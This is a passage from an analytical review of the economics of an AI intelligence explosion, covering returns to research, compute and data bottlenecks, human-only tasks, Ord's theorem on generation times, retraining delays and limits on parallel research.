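The central estimate of r for language models is therefore 1.9 if we measure research input by counting papers, and slightly below one if we use the resources OpenAI paid for. Neither measure is clearly right. The paper count covers only language processing, so it misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections that language models adopted from computer vision. OpenAI also learned from outside research, which the measure of its own resources leaves out. Academic research probably grew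 more slowly than OpenAI did, so including it would lower the measured growth of research input and raise r.

Erdil and colleagues found a more basic problem with the inputs. Often, no available measure of research effort explains the data better than assuming that effort has no effect (λ = 0). The records are too noisy to show what research achieved, so this result doesn't mean that research is useless.

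### How growing compute could distort the estimates

All these estimates for AI come from years when computing power was growing very quickly. Some of the progress attributed to research may have depended on the extra compute, in which case r would be lower in a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips. Chan and colleagues give the example of the Transformer, which brings large efficiency gains when training compute is high but fairly small ones when it is low. Forethought adds that each increase in hardware scale may have made new, easy discoveries possible. A laboratory that stayed at one scale would run out of them.

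Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case. Researchers usually suppose that capability C depends on algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute T, so that C = A × T. Suppose instead that

C = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is whichever of the two is smaller. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises C from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further achieves nothing until the laboratory gets more compute. While T was growing quickly, nobody looking at the record would have noticed this ceiling.

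Real algorithms are less extreme, but the bias seems to exist. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who estimated that algorithmic progress in the main training run was about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest scale. If a laboratory with fixed compute could manage only the slower rate, r would fall by more than half, enough to bring an estimate of 1.9 below one. A leading laboratory might do better, because it already has enormous compute and people have had little time to find the best algorithms for that scale.

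Other errors would make the estimates too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run. The growth equation may also undervalue better researchers, because even a very large number of mediocre researchers might never match one brilliant one. These omissions are hard to quantify, so they justify widening the intervals, but not raising them by any particular amount.

### Multiplying the links of the loop

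The condition that r must exceed one assumes that research labour rises in proportion to A. Cunningham and colleagues drop this assumption and treat each link in the loop separately. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI increases research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, and the strength of the loop is the product of these elasticities. For example, if a 1% improvement in algorithms makes AI 2% more capable, and each 1% increase in capability raises research effort by 0.3%, then a 1% improvement in algorithms raises research effort by 0.6%.

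Progress becomes self-sustaining when

r × (elasticity of research effort to capability) × (elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

Chan and colleagues' condition is the special case in which the last two terms multiply to 1. In the example just given, they multiply to 0.6, so r would have to be above 1.67. A low value for either term can therefore stop the acceleration even if research has good returns.

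Cunningham and colleagues take r to be about one, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to have tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. In past data, doubling training compute raised a model's score by about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. Progress would then sustain itself if each extra point raised research effort by at least about 15%, because 4.5 such increases roughly double the effort. They estimate that AI has not yet reached this threshold.

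An advantage of this version is that a company could measure the missing link directly, by testing how much more research its staff get done with each new model. The threshold is only approximate, because it assumes that r is one, which the estimates above don't establish, and that better algorithms raise capability in the same way as extra compute, which Gundlach's results call into question.

The elasticities can also change as the loop runs. Suppose building a model requires two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. At first, making that process 1% more efficient raises overall efficiency by about 0.5%. Once it is ten times as efficient, it accounts for an eleventh of the remaining cost, so another 1% improvement raises overall efficiency by only about 0.09%. The loop could therefore pass the threshold for a while and then drop below it, which Cunningham and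 colleagues call a growth spurt.

The loop also needs only the abilities that help with AI research. Algorithms could therefore improve faster and faster while AI gets better at other work at an ordinary pace, particularly if that work depends on data the loop doesn't supply.

### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

The growth equation treats doubling the number of researchers as equivalent to making each researcher twice as good. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

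Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute. Tadepalli assumes that people do the remaining tasks and that neither the number of people nor the stock of chips grows.

To sustain an acceleration, AI has to both get cheaper and learn to do new tasks. If it only gets cheaper, the tasks that only people can do limit overall progress. The laboratory also needs AI to get cheaper as it learns new tasks, because otherwise the same amount of AI labour has to be spread over more of them.

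The limit set by human tasks depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which here measures how well extra work on some tasks makes up for too little work on others. If the human staff is L and AI can do a share α of the tasks, then even with unlimited compute, research output can't exceed

L ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

With σ at zero, extra work on one task can't make up for any shortage on another. The ceiling is then twice the output of the human staff alone if AI can do half the tasks, and ten times if it can do 90%. With Tadepalli's preferred σ of 0.61, the ceilings rise to about 6 and 370 times. The human share can therefore shrink quickly enough to allow acceleration even if it never reaches zero.

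Progress speeds up without full automation if two returns are both above one, and eventually slows if either is below one. For each doubling of research effort, the efficiency return is the number of times efficiency doubles, and the capability return is the number of times the human ceiling doubles. The efficiency return is r measured on the cost of running AI instead of training it.

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency return by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of staff at leading laboratories. Efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, or 0.92 and 0.86 as continuous rates, which gives a return of 1.07. Tadepalli estimates the capability return from METR's time horizons. Judging from the lengths of METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After removing the part of the trend due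 to growing compute, Tadepalli gets a capability return of 3.45.

To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli repeated the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges:

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns above one, so progress accelerates | 49% |
| Only the capability return above one | 37% |
| Only the efficiency return above one | 7% |
| Neither above one | 7% |

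The 49% figure depends on the chosen ranges and on a model that leaves out compute for experiments, so Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of an intelligence explosion. Tadepalli puts more trust in the finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, because its return was the lower of the two in 80% of draws.

That finding depends on the capability estimate, which is the less convincing half of the calculation. The estimate assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it, but GPT-5's results are uneven on tasks of similar length. The calculation also treats METR's tidy tasks as representative of AI research. If the work left to people is hard because it takes judgement, AI with longer time horizons could still be unable to do much of it, and the capability return would be lower.

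Despite these problems, there is still a case for separating the two kinds of progress. Chan and colleagues point out that existing estimates of r measure how efficiently a model can be trained, while the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on how efficiently the model runs. Tadepalli's main figure for running costs comes from the falling prices of models whose weights anyone can download. After allowing for better hardware, the price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science fell 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold. At the rate of staff growth Tadepalli uses, the bottom of that interval gives an efficiency return of about 0.5 and the top about 2.2.

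## Limits from computing power, data and human-only tasks

The simplest form of the growth equation has one input, research labour. A real laboratory also needs chips to test its ideas, data to train its models, and people to do whatever AI can't. If automation multiplied research labour a thousandfold while these other inputs stayed the same, a shortage of any one of them could hold back progress.

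### Where research compute goes

Researchers can rarely work out on paper whether a change to a model's design or training will help. They have to train one model with the change and one without it, then compare them. An idea that helps a small model may not help a large one, so they often repeat the comparison at several sizes. If a laboratory runs both versions at a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of the compute of its planned final run, testing this one idea takes 22% as much compute as the final run.

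Experiments use most of the chips that AI companies devote to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI used only about 10% of its 2024 research compute on final training runs for the models it released. Other researchers have found similar proportions at Chinese companies.

AI systems that do research also run on chips, which leaves less computing power for the experiments they design. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that the share of its research compute used to run its internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100% now.

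### How far labour can replace compute

The elasticity of substitution, σ, can describe how easily extra labour makes up for a shortage of compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two into a single quantity of research effort:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is research compute, L is labour and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is one, the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ).

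Suppose the weights are equal, K and L both start at 1, and L rises to 1,000 while K stays at 1. If σ is 0.5, both inner exponents are −1 and effort rises to 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.0005), or about 2. If σ is 2, effort rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × √1000)², or about 266. The table shows how many times research effort grows when compute stays fixed.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
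|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no ceiling |

Whitfill and Wu work out when software progress could accelerate without end on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above one, the usual condition applies and r must exceed one. If σ is exactly one and the weights are equal, r must exceed two. If σ is below one, progress can accelerate without end only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They think this is implausible because a fixed team of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

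A ceiling on effort can still allow a large temporary acceleration. With σ at 0.8, unlimited labour raises effort 16-fold. If λ is 0.7, the pace of progress rises about sevenfold, and the laboratory makes a year's progress in under two months until harder problems slow it down. With σ at 0.5 and the same λ, the pace rises by only about 60%, so the size of the acceleration depends heavily on σ even when σ is below one.

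### Two answers from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from AI companies' spending. A company minimising its research costs should buy more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute. This increase should be larger when compute can more easily replace labour. In their model, σ is the percentage rise in compute per employee for each 1% rise in relative wages.

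The study collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The simple version of its model gave a σ of 2.58, which would easily be high enough to allow an intelligence explosion.

But the total amount of compute may be the wrong thing to count. If researchers learn only from experiments close to the size of the leading models, each useful experiment gets more expensive as those models grow. The other version of the model therefore counts near-frontier experiments:

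number of experiments = x × (research compute ÷ training compute)

Here x accounts for learning from smaller runs. If researchers can learn as much from a run a thousandth of the full size, x is 1,000. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

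The same spending supports different conclusions in the two versions. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies devoted more of their spending to it, as we would expect if it could replace labour. But near-frontier experiments grew so large that the price of each one rose faster than wages. By that measure, the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on the input that was getting more expensive, which suggests that labour could not replace it.

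Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate implies that experiments used about nine times as much compute as final runs, though the two sources may separate research from training differently. Using the wrong ratio doesn't matter if the true ratio stayed constant. If it changed, Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate in particular "could be badly wrong", because they had in effect assumed that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. That estimate also compares years after adjusting for training compute. Because research compute is assumed to be a fixed fraction of training compute, the adjustment removes all variation in it, and the result depends entirely on headcounts, which include sales and office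 staff.

The simple version has better data, but if it were correct, adjusting for training compute should have left σ unchanged. Instead, the adjustment lowered σ from 2.58 to about zero. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive and say it is still unclear whether experiments have to grow along with training runs.

If experiments have to grow with the final model, more efficient algorithms will not relieve the compute shortage by themselves. An algorithm that halves the compute needed for an experiment also lets the laboratory train a final model that is effectively twice as large. The experiments must then double in effective size too, so the same chips can run only as many as before.

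### Ideas that pay off only at scale

The estimates by Hans Gundlach and others also suggest that algorithmic progress is faster in large models than in small ones. Over five years, progress compounds to about 8-fold for small models and 98-fold for the largest. Cunningham and colleagues consider this conclusive evidence against the usual assumption that an algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every model size.

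Such ideas are easy to miss in small tests. For example, a design's advantage might double with each tenfold increase in compute. If it saved nothing at a thousandth of the frontier scale, it would cut the compute needed by a factor of two at a hundredth, four at a tenth and eight at full scale. A laboratory that tested it only at the smallest scale would see no benefit and discard it.

Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more hopeful explanation for the pattern. Laboratories expected to have more compute every year, so they mostly had reason to look for methods that work best at large scale. A laboratory whose chip supply stopped growing might search for better ways to use small training runs, as university groups already do. Nobody knows how much it would find, because leading laboratories have never had to try.

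### Learning more from each experiment

Chan and colleagues list several ways around a shortage of compute: extrapolating better from small experiments, making experiments more efficient, favouring approaches that need less compute, and finding improvements that need no experiments.

Extrapolation seems the most promising. Researchers already use scaling laws, formulas fitted to the results of small models, to predict how larger ones will perform. In the example above, tests at two small sizes would show that the advantage was growing. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, raising x from 100 to 1,000 allows ten times as many useful experiments on the same chips. Their conditions for an explosion treat x as fixed, but AI researchers who improved extrapolation would raise x and so increase the scarce supply of useful experiments.

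Choosing better ideas to test would also save compute. With perfect foresight, Andrej Karpathy's agent would have needed only a thirty-fifth as many trials. Real foresight is much weaker. The model that chose between pairs of language-processing ideas picked the better one only 64% of the time. A few improvements need no trial runs because a mathematician or a computer can prove that they work. For example, AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying matrices is correct for models of any size, but it saves very little compute.

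A METR test reported by Cunningham and colleagues gives some idea of what happens when agents get more money to spend. The agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents' costs included running the AI and renting chips for experiments. Volunteers' accounts of their own work implied that human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% speedup. The agents' first improvements cost less than that, which Cunningham and colleagues suggest is because agents quickly find the easy ones, but progress nearly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars.

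That result is evidence against simply buying more AI labour, although the agents' curve comes from a single run. The result also doesn't show whether chips or good ideas were in short supply, because the budget for both grew together. A better experiment would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed results from such an experiment among the data they wanted from AI companies. They suggested reducing the cost by using AI agents as the labour, or at least asking research managers how much more they could do with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

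### Data and automatic checking

Language models first learned mainly from text on the internet and from examples written by experts. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. Expert examples are also limited, because people may not be able to demonstrate skills beyond their own.

Where a computer can check answers, reinforcement learning avoids both limits, because it needs problems and a way to score the answers but no human solutions. How well this works depends on the field.

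| Field | Way to check an attempt | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Compare the answer or check the proof | A correct result may not be worth having |
| Programming | Run the program and its tests | Code that passes may still be hard to maintain |
| AI research | Train a model and measure it | Large tests are expensive and small ones can mislead |
| Biology | Usually a laboratory experiment | Results can be slow, noisy and costly |

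The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI surpasses the best people within a few years in any domain where it can check its answers and practise thousands of times (quoted in Smith, 2026, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*). He thinks AI research has these properties and will follow mathematics, where an AI has now solved one of the Millennium Prize problems.

The comparison works well for small experiments, because one machine can run a thousand five-minute trials in three and a half days. It works much less well for decisions about the largest models, because a laboratory can't afford a thousand full-size training runs to give its AI practice. Patel's argument is strong if lessons from small experiments carry over to large models. Otherwise, AI research is much more like biology.

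Researchers also disagree about how much of past progress came from data. In one view cited by Cunningham and colleagues, most algorithmic progress has let models learn more from the same data, which would make a data shortage less likely. Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really better data. If he is right, an automated laboratory would need a steady supply of better data. Removing bad text from the training data probably helps only once, but AI could keep designing new practice problems and ways to score them.

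### Tasks that only people can do

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and ten of those days go to decisions that only people can make. Even if AI does everything else instantly, the project still takes ten days. In general, if a share h of the work can't be sped up and the rest becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (h + (1 − h)/s)

If human-only tasks take up a tenth of the original time (h = 0.1), making the rest ten times faster speeds up the work as a whole 5.3-fold. Making the rest a hundred times faster gives a 9.2-fold speedup, and the total cannot exceed tenfold however fast the automated part becomes.

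The maximum speedup rises as AI takes over more of the work. Halving the human share from a tenth to a twentieth doubles it from tenfold to 20-fold. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If AI did nothing to speed up the other 74%, the maximum speedup would be 1.35-fold. The real limit is higher because AI does help with much of that work, but the calculation shows how far a laboratory can be from a tenfold speedup after automating a quarter of its research.

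The formula also assumes that every project needs a fixed amount of human work. A laboratory could reduce that amount by running many small experiments instead of asking a senior researcher to choose one. Tadepalli's model showed how much such substitution can raise the ceiling. But the human work could also grow. If people have to read every result before acting on it, a laboratory that produces ten times as many results has ten times as much to read.

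Chan and colleagues cite a model by Tom Davidson and others in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research causes an explosion despite such bottlenecks, so human-only tasks would not necessarily prevent one. The model can't predict how quickly these tasks will disappear, and Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow progress.

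### Acceleration in narrow skills

Even a successful feedback loop might speed up progress only in the abilities that help with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues call these "narrow" capabilities, and use "broad" for capabilities that are useful in the wider economy.

Whether broad abilities accelerate too depends on how much they gain from each improvement in the algorithms. In Chan and colleagues' example with an r of 1.39, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the last. A broad ability therefore improves faster and faster if each doubling adds more than 76% as much to it as the one before. If each doubling adds 90% as much, for example, the gains shrink more slowly than the time between them, so the ability accelerates. If each doubling adds only half as much, progress in the ability slows down while software progress speeds up.

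A shortage of data could easily push a field below that line. Cunningham and colleagues expect any early acceleration to occur mainly in tasks whose results computers can check, such as programming, mathematics and games. This could still have large effects outside AI, for instance through computational chemistry and new materials. METR's November measurements are consistent with this so far, since models were still weaker at judgement than at coding.

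The gap might not last if a system that was good only at AI research discovered a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help most in fields where data are scarce. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as one way narrow progress could quickly become broad, but it would require the kind of major breakthrough that they suspect such a system would find difficult.

### Naam's case against an imminent explosion

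In September, Ramez Naam brought several of these limits together in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects very rapid progress, but he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. As Smith summarises the case, AI can automate only short pieces of research, each gain in capability produces less of a speedup, progress takes exponentially more money and compute, and there was no sign of acceleration.

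Naam estimates the loop's strength with a model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose own rough calculation gives a smaller gap. They compare two Claude models released more than a year apart, which differ by 16 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of 9% per point when spread over the 16 points. The loop needs about 15% per point, so it would have to be about 1.7 times stronger.

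However, the fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say, and it covers only labour. If labour accounts for a third of research effort and compute for the rest, in line with OpenAI's spending, quadrupling labour productivity raises total effort by about 60%. That is 3% per point, a fifth of what the loop needs. If labour productivity has only doubled, the increase is 1.5% per point, or a tenth. Naam's range is therefore reasonable as an average since early 2025.

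An average over that period could still understate the loop's present strength. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing, since early language models barely helped researchers and recent ones help a great deal. Whether it keeps increasing depends partly on σ. If labour can't easily replace compute, it will contribute a smaller share of research effort as it becomes more abundant, and each new model will help less.

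Smith also cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. This argument is less persuasive, because costs would rise whether r was above or below one.

Naam's follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel will make AI dramatically more capable. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly predicts that adding agents and compute will bring more loss and repetition, and that progress will be closer to linear than exponential. The NanoGPT test supports these views, while Anthropic's experiment with a group of agents on a safety problem is evidence against them. Both experiments had fixed goals that a computer could score, so neither tells us much about a million agents choosing their own research.

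Naam's claim that progress had not accelerated has held up worst. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimate is uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, and reports that the estimate falls to 1.4-fold when the analysis includes models from other laboratories. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

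Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises METR's further finding that no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns had yet appeared that would prevent further acceleration. This counts against the idea that compute or human judgement has already capped the gains. It does not refute Naam's main claim, because Anthropic did not hold its chips and staff fixed. A laboratory can double its pace with help from AI and still need more chips and staff to keep accelerating.

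## Limits from training time and serial work

The growth equation treats software progress as continuous, with every small improvement speeding up research immediately. A faster kernel comes close to doing this, but a better training method adds nothing to the AI workforce until the laboratory has trained a model with it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) finds that this delay makes growth to infinity much harder to achieve but still allows growth fast enough to be dangerous.

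### Between exponential and infinite growth

Models of self-improvement usually assume that the pace of progress is proportional to some power of capability. If that power is above one, capability grows faster than exponentially and reaches infinity at a finite date. In Tadepalli's model, for example, the conditions for self-sustaining acceleration are the same as those for reaching infinity in finite time.

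Ord shows that this equivalence comes from the choice of formula. If instead

dC/dt = C · ln C

then growth is still faster than exponential, but capability stays finite at every date. This could happen if there were C researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number, because they learned a little from one another. The table compares three equations that start at 2 with the same growth rate. One unit of time is how long the exponential takes to double.

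| Time | Pace proportional to C | Pace proportional to C · ln C | Pace proportional to C² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| 1.44 | 5.4 | 19 | no finite value |
| 2 | 8 | 168 | – |
| 3 | 16 | 1.1 million | – |

After one unit of time the two faster curves have almost the same value, even though one is about to reach infinity and the other never will. Growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity is rare in smooth equations, since ordinary diminishing returns would easily rule it out. Ord argues that it becomes the normal kind of faster-than-exponential growth once progress comes in steps.

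### Ord's theorem

If each turn of the loop takes three months and squares capability, a starting level of 2 grows to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 by the end of the first year. Capability is still finite at any given date, because only a finite number of turns can finish by then and each adds a finite amount. The same is true for larger finite gains per turn.

Making the steps shorter can. If they take 3 months, 1.5 months, 0.75 months and so on, the pattern in Solomonoff's chip example, then infinitely many steps fit into six months. Capability now goes to infinity even if each step adds only 1. Ord's theorem covers both cases. If Tₙ is the length of the nth step (its generation time) and ΔCₙ is the gain it brings, then C reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

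T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and ΔC₁ + ΔC₂ + ΔC₃ + … grows without bound

So the step lengths must add up to a finite total, and the total gain must grow without limit. Meeting one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other.

Even if the steps shrink towards zero, infinitely many fit into a finite time only if they shrink fast enough. With steps of 3, 3/2, 3/3, 3/4 months and so on, the laboratory completes 30 steps in the first year and about 1,700 by the end of the second, but the total time grows without limit, so it never completes infinitely many. If the nth step takes 3/n^1.01 months instead, the total is finite, at about 25 years. The two schedules would look almost identical for years.

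The theorem therefore limits whether capability can become infinite more than it limits how dangerous AI could become. In the squaring case, capability never reaches infinity, but it grows more than 30,000-fold in a year. In the case that reaches infinity in six months by adding 1 at a time, capability is still only 12 about four hours before the end, and the 24th step would have to take less than a second. Ord notes that if AI made progress ten times faster and the pace then stopped rising, the world would still get a decade of human-paced progress every year.

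It is easy to confuse generation time (how long each step takes) with doubling time (how long capability takes to double). In the squaring case, the first three-month step doubles capability once, the next doubles it twice, and the two after that double it four and eight times, so the average doubling times are 3, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 months. Anyone who tracked only those numbers would expect capability to become infinite at six months, even though every step still takes three months. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for reinforcement learning. Even with those reports, no amount of data could confirm or rule out an explosion that goes to infinity, because both conditions depend on all the steps still to come.

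Some measures could also reach infinity without much happening. If a system that makes a mistake every hundred hours improves until it never makes one, its average time between failures becomes infinite, while its reliability rises only to 100%. Ord thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat like this. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but the system might still be bad at learning from few examples or having original ideas.

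### What happens when steps stop getting shorter

Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. The quickest loops, such as rewriting a scaffold, would probably run out of improvements if the model stayed the same, and better training methods take months to produce benefits.

If generation time stops shrinking while each step still brings the same percentage gain, growth becomes exponential at a new, faster rate. For example, suppose each step improves the system by 50% and steps shorten from a year to a month. Growth rises from 1.5-fold a year to about 130-fold a year, then stays at that rate until capability nears some ceiling. Growth is faster than exponential only while the steps are getting shorter. This seems a more realistic picture of an explosion than a curve heading for infinity, but it depends on the percentage gain holding up. If each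 step added a fixed amount instead, growth would become linear.

### Trading efficiency for shorter training

The main training run is probably the most important of these delays. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much it would slow an explosion, so the estimates come from simple models.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson, examines the limit from training time in the most detail. Suppose that, ignoring training time, software has to double in quality five times before progress goes twice as fast. To halve the whole cycle, the laboratory must also halve its training time. It can do this by using one doubling of training efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the compute, in half the time. That doubling doesn't make the AI any smarter, so six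 doublings are now needed instead of five. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of its speed takes about 20% longer.

Shortening training runs adds proportionally more to the software progress required when acceleration is sharper. If one doubling of software would otherwise double the pace, the laboratory now needs two. In Chan and colleagues' example, progress becomes ten times as fast after 8.5 doublings. By Davidson's rule, the laboratory would need another 3.3 doublings to cut a three-month training run to nine days, or about 12 in all.

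The note also contains a spreadsheet model in which full automation arrives suddenly, before anyone has shortened the training runs. By then, software efficiency is doubling about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as today. The table gives the number of months until the model's equations reach infinity.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
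|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long. Davidson concludes that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely if training still takes about three months when automation arrives, unless improvements that need no retraining are large.

These figures are an imperfect measure of how much retraining slows progress. With retraining, the model splits compute equally between training and research. Without it, all compute goes to research, so some of the delay comes from having less research compute. The model also assumes that one AI trains continuously and improves every day, which leaves out the wait for a training run to finish, the delay that Ord's theorem is about. A laboratory that could use an AI only after its training run ended would probably start more slowly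 than the table suggests, and it would not reach infinity unless its runs shortened quickly enough.

Daniel Eth and Davidson expect that training runs could become very short. In their Forethought report on automated AI research, they imagine a laboratory with two-month training runs that achieves a 30-fold gain in training efficiency. It could use a factor of three to cut the run to 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable model. If it kept doing this, training time could approach zero, so they think retraining would delay an intelligence explosion but probably not prevent one. This requires that the length of the runs not level off. Runs of 60, 45, 40 and 37.5 days get shorter every time, but if the pattern continues they never fall below 30 days.

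Laboratories would have a strong reason to try to shorten training runs if methods were improving quickly. Suppose a run would take three months if it began today, and training efficiency doubles every month. A laboratory that waits a month can train the same model in a month and a half, finishing two weeks earlier than if it had started today. Laboratories choose long runs now partly because methods improve slowly.

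How short training runs can get depends on how much of the work must happen in order. Each small adjustment in a run starts from the result of the last. A run with a million adjustments of eight seconds each takes 93 days. Extra chips shorten it only if they speed up each adjustment or let the laboratory make fewer, larger ones. Davidson's calculation assumes that a run with half the compute takes half the time, and he warns that retraining could slow an explosion much more if that assumption is wrong.

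Testing adds to the cycle too. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving systems, points out that a larger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily shorten the next, and lists rising validation costs among the possible limits on growth. If a laboratory cuts training from 90 days to nine but still spends two weeks testing each model, its cycle falls from 104 days to 23, a 4.5-fold speedup despite the tenfold cut in training time. The laboratory could skip some of the tests, but it would then know less about the model it was putting in charge of the next round of research.

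### Improving one model repeatedly

A lab can avoid long training runs for a while by repeatedly training the same model further or by improving its scaffold. Forethought cites an analysis in which single improvements of this kind often raised a model's performance in particular areas as much as using five times the training compute would have, and occasionally as much as using a hundred times would have. If each round took days, the feedback loop would repeat much faster than if it required a new model every few months.

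Gains in particular areas may not add up to a better researcher, however. Nobody knows how many rounds can improve one model before it needs replacing, and Chan and colleagues leave the question open. If one model can support most of a laboratory's progress, the three-month training run hardly limits the speed of a takeoff, but if models soon need replacing, each new burst of progress has to wait for another long run.

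### How many researchers can work at once

Automation could give a laboratory millions of AI researchers, but extra workers don't speed up a task whose steps depend on one another. In the growth equation, λ accounts for duplicated effort, but a large enough workforce can still make progress at any speed. Trammell (2026) disputes this assumption in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, using the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test each improvement before the next round.

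Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, adds what he calls parallelization technology, which is whatever lets people or AIs divide up research, coordinate it and combine the results. Software that manages a team of AI agents is one example. Useful research effort is then limited by the number of researchers or the number that this technology can keep usefully busy, whichever is smaller.

If λ is 0.7, for example, and a laboratory grows from a thousand researchers to a million, the growth equation implies that progress becomes about 126 times as fast. If the laboratory can coordinate only 100,000 of them, progress becomes about 25 times as fast and the other 900,000 add nothing. That is still an enormous speedup. The limit matters most for later growth, because adding researchers would achieve nothing until the laboratory could coordinate more of them.

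Trammell distinguishes three outcomes. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual condition for an explosion still applies. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than the technology being developed, the explosion happens later. If it only keeps up well enough for exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate without making it rise forever. An r above one is therefore necessary for an explosion on fixed inputs but no longer sufficient. We can't predict from past data which outcome to expect, because in Trammell's view research has usually been limited by a shortage of researchers, not by a lack of ways to coordinate them.

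Automated researchers may be far easier to coordinate than people. New copies start with the same knowledge and can read one another's experiment logs without any training, so Trammell expects the ceiling to rise sharply when AI takes over the research. But copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots. He suggests that quantum mechanics may have advanced faster with one Einstein and one Bohr than with a hundred Einsteins. *Does AI speed up research?* describes a similar problem with agents in March 2026. They could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of a professional's work, but running an agent twice didn't produce two weeks' worth.

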